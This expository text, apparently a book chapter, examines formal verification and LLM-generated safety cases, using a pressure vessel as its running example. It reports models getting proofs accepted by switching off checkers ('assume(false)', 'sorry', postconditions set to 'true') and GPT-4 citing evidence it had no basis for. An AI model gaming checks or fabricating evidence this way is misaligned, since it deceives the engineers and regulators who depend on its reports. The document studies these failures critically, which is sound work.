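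Engineers can also train several surrogates from different starting points and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Agreement is less informative, because surrogates trained on the same runs can all be wrong in the same way. The most direct check is to run the full solver on a sample of cases, with extra cases near the pressure limit, where a small error can change the conclusion.

Boeing's analysis went ahead even though the engineers' own slide contained the equivalent of a range warning. For the vessel, the software would be safer if it returned no pressure for cases outside the training data and sent them to the full solver. The solver's results would still need their own validation for those conditions.

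## Proving that software meets its specification

The shut-off program in each of the vessel's protection channels is short enough to prove correct. Unlike a test, which covers one input, a proof covers every input that its assumptions allow.

Proof also suits automation best, because finding a proof is hard but checking one is easy. A language model can harmlessly try hundreds of wrong approaches, since a proof checker rejects any proof with an invalid or missing step. The engineers need to trust only the checker, which is ordinary software. Unlike a hazard list, which looks finished even when an entry is missing, a proof that skips a case fails the check. Under ISO 26262, a reliable checker justifies high confidence in catching the model's errors (TD1), so the model itself needs no qualification.

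The checker can't confirm that the proved statement is the one the plant needs. As language models get better at proofs, proving the wrong statement becomes the main risk.

### What each method guarantees

Static analysis examines a program without running it. Suppose the vessel's sensor delivers a number from 0 to 4,095, and the program multiplies it by 20 and stores the result in a variable that holds at most 65,535. The largest result, 81,900, does not fit, so it wraps round to 16,364 and a very high pressure looks like a low one. A sound analyser finds every error of the kinds it covers because it overestimates the range of values each variable can take, but this also causes false alarms about values that never occur. In 2003 Astrée, a sound analyser, showed that the flight control software of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of C, was free of run-time errors such as overflow.

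An unsound analyser skips difficult cases to keep false alarms down. It can find many real errors, but a clean report does not show that the program has no errors left. Even a sound analyser usually checks only for general errors such as overflow, so it would pass a program that opens a valve when it should close it.

A model checker can test that kind of property. Suppose the program closes the valve after two high readings in a row, and an operator's reset button sets the count of high readings back to zero. The state consists of the reading (high or low), the count (0, 1 or 2), the button (pressed or not) and the valve command (open or close), so there are 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. The engineers use the checker to test whether the program always closes the valve within three cycles if the reading stays high. The checker returns a counterexample in which the operator presses reset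 after every high reading, so the count never reaches two.

Real programs have far more states. Two 16-bit readings alone have about 4.3 billion combinations, so engineers simplify the model or check only a limited number of steps. A clean result then applies to the simplified model or to that number of steps.

Interactive proof has no such limit on size. A person or a program supplies the steps in a proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), and a small core program, the kernel, checks each step. Dafny and Verus need less detail because the programmer writes a contract for each function and some hints, and an automatic solver fills in the rest. A contract has a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which the result must satisfy.

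The trusted base is everything that, if faulty, could make a false result look proved. Lean's is mainly its kernel, and engineers can run a second, independent checker on the same proof. Dafny's is larger because it includes the solver and the program that translates code into logic.

### A proved controller that leaves the valve open

Suppose the requirement is to close the feed valve when, and only when, the pressure exceeds 8 bar. A first attempt in Dafny might look like this:

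```
method Control(reading: real, limit: real) returns (close: bool)
  ensures reading > limit ==> close
{
  close := reading > limit;
}
```

The line that starts with "ensures" is the postcondition, which requires the program to command the valve to close if the reading exceeds the limit. The proof takes one step, because the code sets "close" to true in exactly that case. But a program that always closes the valve would also meet this postcondition, and the plant could never run. Replacing the one-way arrow with "if and only if" rules out that program.

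The more dangerous error is still possible because the contract covers only the sensor's reading. If the sensor freezes at 6 bar while the pressure climbs to 11 bar, the program still satisfies the contract, but the valve stays open.

To prove something about the pressure, the engineers have to add an assumption that links the sensor reading to the pressure, for example that the two always differ by at most 0.2 bar. A pressure above 8 bar then implies a reading above 7.8 bar, so the program must close the valve whenever the reading exceeds 7.8 bar. The engineers have to accept that the valve will sometimes close slightly early. A frozen sensor violates the assumption, but the assumption is now written down, and the safety case must include evidence for it.

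The engineers can also extend the specification. Readings from a working sensor usually flicker a little, so the specification could require the program to close the valve after 50 identical readings. This would catch a frozen sensor, but not one that drifts low while still flickering. Comparing the two channels' sensors would catch the drift, unless both drift together.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes followed this pattern. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading from one sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby list the crashes among system failures, in which components can work as required and still cause a disaster, sometimes after another component has failed.

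### The record of verified software

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like the source program. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported testing it and other C compilers with randomly generated programs and finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs across the compilers. In CompCert, the errors that produced wrong code were in a front end that the proof did not then cover. After the developers fixed these, testing that used about six years of processor time found no more. Another fault occurred even though the proof was valid, because the proof relied on a formal description of the PowerPC processor that omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction.

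The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has about 8,700 lines of C, and its developers proved in 2009 that the code meets its specification. The proof uncovered 144 defects, after earlier testing and use had found 16. The developers assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written assembly code were correct. Later work removed the need to assume this of the compiler for some processors by proving that the machine code matches the C. The proofs still do not cover faulty hardware.

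In a 2017 study, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems and found 16 bugs in the specifications, the verification tools, and the unverified code that connected the systems to the network and the disk. They found no bugs in the proved protocols.

For the vessel, the trusted base includes the compiler, the processor and the code that fetches the sensor reading. The engineers should list these next to the proof, because each needs its own evidence.

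### Language models as provers

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison from 2025. In vericoding, a model receives a formal specification and writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, and most solutions take fewer than 100 lines. The models had five attempts at most of the tasks and received the checker's error messages after each attempt.

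| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The right-hand column contains the figures that people usually quote, but a project with one model should expect something closer to the middle column.

Results from 2026 are much higher on some tasks. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), agents without special tools solved 93 to 100 of 100 software verification tasks in Lean. These tasks differ from those of 2025, so the two years' figures are not directly comparable. This test is now too easy to separate the best systems. The software around the model also affects the results. With the researchers' system, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 100 tasks on Codex and 67 to 70 on OpenCode.

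In 2025, models already succeeded more often when they received a finished program and only had to prove it correct. On DafnyBench, a set of 782 such tasks in Dafny, Bursuc and colleagues measured 89% for Claude Opus 4.1, up from a best result of 68% in June 2024. *Vero* (2026) tests GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 on whole software repositories. It counts a repository as solved only if the agent proves every specification, because the code may violate any specification left unproved.

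Systems succeed much less often when they also have to produce the specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) tested their own system, built on Claude Opus 4.7, on 687 Rust programming problems. It succeeded end to end in 7.8% of attempts. The best earlier result they cite is 5.5%, for GPT-5.5, though under different conditions.

A model can also get a proof accepted by weakening the task. Bursuc and colleagues checked for commands that switch off the checker, such as "assume(false)" in Dafny and "sorry" in Lean, and for postconditions that a model had replaced with "true". They also stopped the models from editing the specifications. A project should take the same precautions and check which axioms a Lean proof uses, because a false axiom can prove anything.

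### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Even when a model doesn't cheat, an accepted proof may establish very little. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of successful solutions, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and a further 15% were poor translations from another language. In Dafny, the models wrote trivial programs when specifications were weak. A model given the first contract for the vessel could likewise write a program that always closes the valve.

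Vempaty and colleagues found a more extreme case when they rebuilt another group's system with Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1% of its outputs on a set of simple programming tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted outputs had no postcondition. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification, though a postcondition can be meaningful without doing so. The other group's prompt had not asked for postconditions, so the fault lies in using "percentage verified" as the measure of success. In Vempaty and colleagues' own system, every proof was tied to a specification, yet 11% to 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests.

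A specification can also be nearly right but still accept a wrong result. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the shortest list from a collection. The generated contract required the result to have the right length, but not to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9].

Researchers examined 7,081 generated programs that Verus had accepted, mostly from older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. Each contract had to pass three checks: it could not be trivially true or impossible to satisfy, it had to handle concrete examples correctly, and Verus had to prove it equivalent to a reference contract. Only 42.3% passed all three. The programs that failed are not all wrong, because 55% of them failed only the equivalence proof, and a failed proof attempt does not show that two contracts differ.

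Some of the reference contracts had problems too. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 of the 762 for review and judged 36 to be possibly defective. Repairing one of them made it equivalent to 10 of the 11 generated contracts that had failed against it. When a generated specification disagrees with an expert's, engineers should therefore examine both.

### Testing the specification against the requirement

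Back-translation is the test that takes the least effort. Someone who has not seen the requirement puts the formal contract into plain words, and the engineers compare the result with the requirement. For the vessel, the result would be "the valve closes when the reading exceeds the limit", and an attentive engineer would notice that "pressure" has become "reading". A language model can do the translation, but it may write what the author probably meant instead of the contract's literal meaning.

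A model is also an unreliable judge of whether a specification is correct. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications. It approved 49 of the 191 that concrete test cases had shown to be wrong.

Those test cases came from 581 programming contest problems, for which models had to write specifications from plain-language descriptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% right, GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%. A model could write a wrong specification for a problem it was able to solve in code. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 153 of 187 such wrongly specified problems when asked for ordinary Python.

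Examples of wrong behaviour are essential. Counting only the cases that a specification should accept, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77% instead of 58%. The vessel's first contract shows why:

| Pressure | Reading | Valve command | Correct under the requirement? | Accepted by the first contract? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 bar | 9 bar | Close | Yes | Yes |
| 9 bar | 9 bar | Stay open | No | No |
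| 5 bar | 5 bar | Close | No | Yes |
| 11 bar | 6 bar | Stay open | No | Yes |

The last two rows show both errors in the contract. To write the fourth row, someone had to think of a sensor that sticks low, a failure the FMEA already lists. Such examples are easy to find by turning each line of the FMEA into a test case for the specification. The table also needs separate columns for the actual pressure and the sensor reading, because a test with only the program's inputs could not show the problem.

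Mutation, the deliberate introduction of small errors, measures how good the examples are. Wang and colleagues made 943 altered contracts and counted how many their examples detected:

| Effect of the change | Altered contracts | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes inputs that the contract should cover | 394 | 391 |
| Admits inputs that the contract should exclude | 62 | 46 |
| Guarantees too little | 415 | 334 |
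| Guarantees more than necessary | 72 | 0 |

The program still satisfied the 72 stricter guarantees, so no correct example contradicted them. Such a contract may reject other good programs, but it does not accept an unsafe one. Guarantees that are too weak matter more for safety, and the examples failed to detect about one in five of them.

Engineers can also alter the program to test the contract. If they replace the vessel's code with "always close" and the proof still succeeds, the contract is too weak. None of these methods will reveal a danger that the requirement itself omits, such as loss of cooling.

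### Language models that review static-analysis results

Some projects give a language model the output of a static analyser and ask it to judge the code. The model can then repeat the analyser's errors, much as people do with automated aids. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) measured how often this happens, using 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each made up of a function with a security flaw and its repaired version. Eleven model configurations from four vendors carried out 16,572 audits.

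The researchers kept the code the same and changed only the analyser's notes. One group of audits had no notes, and another had true ones. A third group had a false assurance, for example that line 12 checks a value when it does something else. A fourth had false alarms that the repaired function lacked a check it in fact had. A reader could disprove every false note from the code shown.

Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points, which could be chance. False assurances caused models to miss flaws. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions with true notes, but 64% with false assurances about the same operations. The largest drop was 19 points, for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy for any model. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on the repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because they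 led it to search for the supposedly missing check and find it.

The models' answers fit this explanation. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. Seven other models, tested under a plan fixed in advance, showed the same imbalance on average, though one, Kimi K2.6, did not.

Deepseek-chat could disprove most false assurances but often did not try to during an audit. When asked to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, even though false assurances may be harder to disprove because the model has to establish that a check is absent.

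Changing the instructions to present assurances as claims to verify did not reliably help. It raised detection from 64% to 82% in the first experiment, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, a difference that could be due to chance. A separate checking step worked better. In this step, one call to the model compared each note with the code and quoted the deciding line, and the refuted notes were then listed in the input to the audit. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. For Qwen-Plus, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

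The study used short, isolated functions and artificial notes, so the size of the effect in a real project is uncertain. Its direction still matters for safety work, where most of the evidence consists of assurances. If the analyser's report on the vessel's program includes a note that line 12 limits the sensor value, a separate step should retrieve line 12 and confirm that it does before any model or engineer relies on the note. Where a sound analyser or a proof checker can test the claim, rerunning that tool is better than asking a language model.

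## Drafting the safety case and the licence application

The vessel's engineers now have a hazard list, a fault tree, a pressure simulation and a proof about the valve program. The safety case has to connect these to the claim that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. A language model can draft that argument from a prompt alone, fill in a template, or search the project's documents for evidence. These methods differ mainly in where the facts come from, so a reviewer has to check different things for each.

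### Drafting from a prompt

Sivakumar, Shan and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation*, asked GPT-4 to recreate two short published safety cases. One covers an X-ray machine like those that scan people at airports, and the other software that recognises the state of the road from tyre noise. The simplest prompt gave only the system, the purpose of the case and the notation to use (GSN). Other prompts added information about the system, the rules of GSN, or both. GPT-4 answered each prompt four times for each system, producing 32 cases.

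Two graduate students and a faculty member compared the results with the originals on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). The average was 3.0 for the tyre-noise cases and 3.4 for the X-ray cases, which means "moderately correct" or slightly worse. The raters also judged whether elements absent from the originals could reasonably have been included, and those scores were better, at 2.7 and 2.3.

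One of these additions would be a serious error in a real project. In one run, GPT-4 added a goal about compliance with safety standards to the X-ray case and supported it with "compliance certification documents" and training records. Sivakumar and colleagues count these as valid GSN elements, and a safety case for such a machine could well contain them. But the prompt for this run included no information about the system, so GPT-4 cited the documents without any evidence that they existed.

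A draft written this way can still serve as an outline. The engineers should delete any items of evidence that do not apply to their vessel and treat the rest as evidence they need to obtain.

### Filling in a pattern

An assurance case pattern is a reusable argument with blanks. A simple one for the vessel could look like this:

- Goal: the risk from {hazard} is acceptable.
- Strategy: argue over each cause of {hazard}.
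- Goal, once per cause: {safeguard} stops {cause} from leading to {hazard}.
- Evidence, once per cause: {document}.

If the engineers have found six causes of overpressure, the finished argument needs six copies of the last two lines. An ordinary program can make these copies from a table of causes, safeguards and documents, and researchers built such programs before language models were available. If the table has no document for a cause, the program leaves a visible blank. A language model can also work from running text, but it may fill the blank with a plausible invention.

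In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024) rewrote patterns as formal rules, such as a rule that a certain strategy needs at least one goal of a certain type. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo then filled in the patterns for four systems, producing 320 cases from eight versions of the prompt. The most successful version combined the rules with information about the system and one example of a completed pattern.

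The researchers compared the output with human-written cases using three measures. Exact match counts elements with identical wording, and BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share. Semantic similarity converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the lists. These are GPT-4o's median scores with the most successful prompt, where 1 is a perfect match:

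| System | Exact match | BLEU | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS XU) | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Underwater robot (BlueROV2) | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Infusion pump (GPCA) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Instant messaging (IM Software) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.71 |

Without this material in the prompt, the highest median exact-match score was 0.05, so most of the agreement came from what people had put into the prompt.

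Odu and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to rules that don't specify how many copies of an element are needed. For the underwater robot, the human-written case had 24 elements, while one of GPT-4o's had 42 and one of GPT-4 Turbo's had 18. GPT-4 Turbo wrote one goal only once when it should have appeared three times. In the vessel's case, the same error would leave causes of overpressure out of the argument, although a script could catch it by comparing the argument with the hazard list.

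GPT-4o made the opposite error, which is harder to notice. It wrote out two branches that the human authors had deliberately left undeveloped. An undeveloped branch shows readers that work remains, so completing it hides the gap.

Results also depended on which completed pattern the prompt used as its example. GPT-4o's exact-match score for the robot was 0.65 with one example and between 0.20 and 0.21 with three others, while GPT-4 Turbo's stayed between 0.72 and 0.78. A project should therefore retest its prompt after changing the example.

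### A self-driving system and a logic check

*LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, by the same group (Odu, Belle and Wang), tests the method on part of a larger system, the component of a self-driving system that predicts where other road users will go. The researchers first wrote a safety case with 38 elements by hand, then had GPT-4o recreate it. GPT-4o reached an average exact match of 0.39 and a semantic similarity of 0.82 when given the pattern, an example and the material from their manual work, compared with 0.01 and 0.21 when given only a short request.

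The handwritten case is a doubtful standard. To find hazards, the researchers combined each of the component's five functions with a single guide word, "wrongly", so their list includes a wrong prediction of an obstacle's position but not a late or missing one. They also assumed that nobody had detected erroneous behaviour in operation. The engineers who built Apollo have not reviewed the case. Even a word-for-word reproduction by GPT-4o would have these weaknesses. The experiment shows that once people have done the hazard analysis, the model can arrange the material in a pattern, though not very accurately.

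Trusta, a tool by Chen, Deng and Du, also checks the argument's logic. A language model drafts the argument and translates its claims into formulas, which a person can correct. A solver then tests whether the lower claims imply the claim above them. In tests with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, the generated cases were 50% to 80% similar to human-written ones.

The solver may be more useful than the drafting. In the vessel's safety case, it would reject the inference from one failure in 100 demands for each channel to one in 10,000 for both until the engineers stated the assumption that the channels fail independently. A reviewer could then ask about the sticky deposit.

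### What similarity to a reference leaves out

Most of these studies measure how closely a generated case resembles a human-written one, which is a poor guide to whether its argument is sound. "The valve closes before the pressure reaches 8 bar" and "the valve closes after the pressure reaches 8 bar" share eight of their nine words, but only the first describes a working safeguard. A correct paraphrase of the first could score lower than the second.

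This kind of measure also penalises a draft that improves on the reference. If the engineers' own case omits loss of cooling, a draft that repeats the omission can score 100%, while a draft that includes the hazard scores lower. Averages also don't reflect how important each element is, so a wrong claim about the shut-off valves counts no more than a wrong document title.

The published scores show that the measures can be unreliable, because they can disagree about which prompt is better. In the tyre-noise experiment, adding information about the system improved the raters' average from 3.5 to 2.8 (lower is better), but semantic similarity fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88. For the infusion pump, removing the system information from GPT-4o's prompt cut semantic similarity from 0.73 to 0.37 but raised exact match from 0.22 to 0.35.

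In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) remeasured generated cases from both research groups' datasets by comparing individual elements and the links between them. The average semantic similarity for the X-ray and tyre-noise cases was 0.04, compared with nearly 0.9 when Sivakumar and colleagues compared whole documents. The gap is far too large to reflect the quality of the arguments, so a score means little unless the reader knows how it was calculated.

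Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that language models capture content better than structure. The generated X-ray and tyre-noise cases matched 99% of the human-written elements, but the F1 score for the links was 0.18. For the pattern-based cases, the figures were 75% and 0.50. The element and link scores both call for caution. The published formula for matching elements sets no minimum similarity, so a generated case with enough elements could match nearly all the human-written ones regardless of content. The original data also had no links for the generated cases, and the researchers had GPT-4o add them afterwards, which may have introduced some of the wrong links.

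### Drafting from the project's documents

In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and gives relevant passages to the model, which can then cite a source for each statement. Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues used retrieval to write security assurance cases for a wildfire monitoring system under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (*An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, 2026).

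The program splits design documents, test reports and audit records into overlapping passages of 3,000 characters and indexes them. The model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, receives one legal requirement and a short description of the product. It writes a search query, reads the results and refines the query until it rates the material as sufficient. It then writes a tree of claims, arguments and evidence, in which each item of evidence can point to a document. Everything runs on local machines, so confidential documents stay inside the company.

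The program wrote 70 cases for seven requirements. Of their 356 items of evidence, 307 (86.2%) cited a source. The researchers say this figure measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct. For the vessel, a draft might claim that both valves close within two seconds and cite a real test report that covers only one valve. By this measure, the citation would count as a success. But an engineer could use it to find the error in a few minutes, which is an advantage over drafting from a prompt.

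The other 49 items had no source. Ikhwantri and colleagues suggest using such items to find gaps in the documentation before an audit. This could save a small company trouble, but the search may have missed an existing document, so someone has to check before concluding that a test is missing.

The researchers also trained a smaller model to judge whether each piece of text supports the claim above it. It agreed with labels derived from an independent audit on 21 of 24 test pairs (88%). The product's owner, a co-author, then reviewed some of its decisions and explanations. In the same configuration, the owner considered only 42% of the decisions technically correct and rated the explanations 3.06 out of 5 on average. Both percentages are imprecise because there were so few examples, but the difference between them is a reason not to let this checker approve evidence by itself.

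Citations also can't show that a case covers everything it should. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) makes this point about legal and procedural obligations and proposes a separate program that decides what may enter the record. The program would check, for example, that every claim has evidence and that the argument lists its assumptions. It could reject a claim that lacks a test report, but it couldn't detect a hazard that the case omits.

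In *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) propose a more complete record for medical devices. Each statement would be recorded with its sources and their versions, its assumptions, any signs of weak support, and an expert's decision with a reason. If a software change alters the timing of an infusion pump's alarm, the system would retrieve the affected hazards, tests and earlier decisions, and the model would suggest updates for experts to accept, edit or reject.

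This arrangement keeps the reason for each decision, which a finished paragraph does not. But it is still a proposal, and the researchers plan to compare it with prompting alone and with ordinary retrieval, using private or newly written cases that a model is unlikely to have seen. They intend to measure coverage, correctness, unsupported claims and the time experts spend on review, rather than text similarity. They would not count a longer list of hazards as an improvement by itself.

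### NASA's objection to the evidence

Two NASA engineers, Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman, looked for scientific support for the enthusiasm about language models in certification. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), they found 14 works on the subject. Seven proposed using the models to generate arguments, six to generate defeaters, and four to translate parts of an argument into formal logic; some proposed more than one use. Only eight of the 14 described a study of how well the proposal worked.

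| Type of study | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge check | Whether a model can answer questions about the notation | The answers are in online manuals, and knowing a notation is different from judging safety |
| Replication check | Whether a model can reproduce human-written arguments or defeaters | The model may have seen the examples, which are small and may not be worth copying |
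| Comparison of models or prompts | Which one comes closest to a human-written text | It usually relies on the same reference texts, so it has the same weaknesses |

In one knowledge check, Sivakumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a quiz with 13 questions about the rules of GSN and 6 requests for small examples. They gave it an A, although it got the shapes for assumptions and justifications wrong. Graydon and Lehman object that such a quiz confuses a drawing of an argument with the argument itself. An engineer may know all the GSN symbols without understanding what causes a hazard such as an overheating vessel.

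The replication checks used examples from academic papers that predate the models' training data, so a model may have repeated text it had already seen. The examples also leave out much of what an aircraft project must show under its standards. Graydon and Lehman therefore see no evidence that the ability to reproduce these examples extends to writing a full safety argument in any field. They do not identify a separate flaw in the studies that compare models, but those studies produce the same kind of data. They can show which of two models copies a reference better, even if neither would write a sound safety case for a new system.

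The second part of their objection concerns cost, which six of the 14 works give as a reason for using language models. Graydon and Lehman reply that safety cases are expensive because of the data gathering and thinking behind them, and ask how much anyone can save by automating some typing. Suppose a section takes 80 hours of investigation and 20 hours of writing. A tool that halves the writing time saves 10 hours, and 10 extra hours of checking would cancel the saving.

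The tool could also make engineers' thinking worse. Supervising a draft is a different task from writing one, and Graydon and Lehman note that nobody knows how well engineers do the supervising. They list 14 open questions, including whether people would still notice evidence against a claim and look for more evidence when they need it. They also argue that if a model has learned common patterns of argument, a fairer comparison may be with engineers who are given those patterns directly, or a checklist of common defeaters.

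The criticism of the studies is convincing, but it does not prove that the tools fail. The cost argument is also weaker for gathering data than for thinking, because a search tool can find a test report among thousands of files. An experiment could measure whether this saves more time than checking the draft takes.

### Replies and later results

*Addressing NASA Concerns About LLM Use in Safety-Critical Development* (Kirilenko, 2025) is one reply, by the chief product officer of Parasoft, a company that sells testing tools. He accepts that language-model safety arguments are experimental and that a qualified person must build and approve the final argument. He proposes that conventional tools first produce and sort the evidence, so that the model only summarises verified results, with links to the raw data.

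This would prevent some invented evidence, but a summary can still leave out the one result that matters. Kirilenko imagines a model that condenses a 50,000-line analysis report into ten defect patterns in 45 seconds. An engineer who reads only those patterns depends on the model having sorted the report correctly. Kirilenko also believes the time savings are "very real" but gives no measurements, and he advises users to compare the hours saved with the hours of extra review.

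In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Robin Bloomfield (2025), who works on assurance methods with John Rushby, asks whether AI would do any better. He expects that projects must justify using AI for now, but may later have to justify not using it. He also distinguishes people who produce a good case because they struggled from people who produce one despite struggling. If engineers came to understand their vessel through the struggle, a tool that removes it could improve the document but leave them knowing less about the vessel.

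Later studies have answered part of NASA's criticism. The wildfire project used private company documents and real audit records, so its model was not simply recreating a published example. Gangopadhyay and colleagues, who reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, also say that public examples and text similarity are not sufficient tests. But the wildfire study does not report how long engineers would need to check and correct the 70 cases, and the medical-device study has not begun its evaluation. The main test, which is still missing, would have engineers prepare comparable cases with and without a tool, and would count the total hours and the errors left at the end.

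### A nuclear licence application in one day

In March 2026 the US Department of Energy reported that AI had produced a 208-page draft licence application in one day, instead of the usual four to six weeks. Designing a reactor and analysing its accidents takes longer than that, so the four to six weeks must be the time people need to put existing engineering work into the form the regulator expects. The AI gave valuable help with this tedious job, but it did not automate the safety analysis.

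The two durations also exclude the time needed to check the draft. If an expert needs 15 minutes to compare each page with its sources, 208 pages take 52 hours, which is more than a working week. Correcting errors and looking for omissions add to that time. To judge the saving, a nuclear operator would need to know not only the page count and drafting time, but also what documents the tool received, who checked the draft, how many errors they found, and how many hours they spent.

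The time saved is also small compared with the whole process. A presidential order of May 2025 told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Even a saving of six weeks, with no time spent on extra checking, would equal only about 8% of that period, and the applicant's own engineering takes much longer. A poor draft could easily cancel the saving if the regulator has to send questions back.

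The Department's report is part of a wider effort. In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced that they would work on tools to assemble the engineering and safety reports for licence applications. *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models* (Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, examines how measures of a model's uncertainty could help explain its output to the nuclear industry. With a reliable measure, reviewers could check the weakest pages first, but it would not help them find omissions.

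The NRC has also started to use AI in its own reviews. A search tool can help its staff find earlier decisions and compare an application with the rules, and the staff can check each passage it returns. The risk is greater if they rely on a model to summarise the application or pick out what deserves attention. If the applicant and the regulator use similar models, the review may be less independent than it appears, because both could overlook the same hazard, much as one deposit can jam both of the vessel's valves.

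Nuclear regulators have not ruled out such tools. In 2024 the British, Canadian and American regulators published joint considerations for AI in nuclear applications. Under these, the attention an AI system needs depends on how serious its failure would be and how autonomously it works. In Britain, ONR also expects openness about AI in safety cases.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, raise the more basic objection that preparing the licensing documents is itself part of making a plant safe. An engineer who has to explain why the vessel's two channels are independent may realise while writing that the same liquid flows through both valves. A model can write that explanation without anyone noticing the problem, and a reviewer who reads a fluent paragraph may miss it too.

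This objection is strongest when the writing forces engineers to work out the reasoning for the first time. It applies less to moving a finished analysis into another format, which is probably most of what the one-day draft involved. But a new format can require something the original analysis never covered, such as the basis for treating two failures as independent. If the tool fills in that field instead of leaving it empty, the engineers lose the reminder to go back and find out.

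## Looking for flaws in a finished safety case

A reviewer of the vessel's safety case checks that the argument is well formed, with support for every claim and no gaps between the steps, and looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. Ordinary programs are good at much of the first task. Researchers have been testing language models on finding defeaters since 2024.

### Objections to claims, inferences and evidence

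Khakzad Shahandashti (2024), in *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters*, distinguishes defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater casts doubt on a claim, an undercutting defeater on an inference, and an undermining defeater on a piece of evidence. The vessel's case is open to all three:

| Defeater | Part of the case under attack | Objection |
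|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | Claim: the engineers have identified every credible cause of overpressure | Unless the cooling can fail, so that the pressure keeps rising after both valves close |
| Undercutting | Inference: each channel fails on one demand in 100, so both fail on one in 10,000 | Unless one sticky deposit can jam both valves |
| Undermining | Evidence: test records in which both valves close within two seconds | But the fitters tested the valves with clean water |

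The undercutting objection is easy to overlook because the failure rate given for each channel, one in 100 demands, may be correct, and only the inference from those rates to the joint failure rate is wrong.

Eliminative argumentation makes such objections part of the safety case. The engineers write each doubt next to the statement it applies to, then try to remove it with evidence or further argument. Confidence in a claim grows only as they remove the reasons to doubt it. For example, they could answer the objection about the deposit by fitting a different type of valve in one channel and showing that the liquid does not clog it. Someone can question that evidence too. If a doubt is justified, the engineers have to change the claim or the vessel. Any doubts they can't remove stay in the case as residual risks.

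Looking for flaws counteracts the habit of collecting support for a conclusion that everyone already believes. The review of the Nimrod accident found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway".

However, the number of doubts removed is a poor measure of confidence. Removing 19 out of 20 can justify less confidence than removing 2 out of 3 if the one that remains is serious, like the sticky deposit. Using a language model can make the count even less informative, because it can generate any number of trivial doubts that are easy to remove.

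### What a program can check

The GSN standard sets out four steps for a reviewer: understand the argument, check its form, check that it is complete and clear, and then criticise it. The second step is largely mechanical. If the engineers store the case as a set of elements and links, a short script can find:

- two elements with the same identifier
- a claim with no support
- a piece of evidence that no claim uses
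- circular support, in which a claim is among its own reasons.

Circular support is hard to see in a long document. The vessel's case might use the valves' low failure rate to justify testing them only once a year, and 60 pages later use the yearly tests to justify the low failure rate. A program finds the circle by following the links down from each claim and checking whether they lead back to it.

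Projects should use a script to check for duplicated identifiers, because language models are less reliable at it. Yu and colleagues found that their four models usually spotted at least half of the duplicates in a case, but not always all of them. In the safety case for an infusion pump, two goals were labeled G3 and only one lacked support, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both did.

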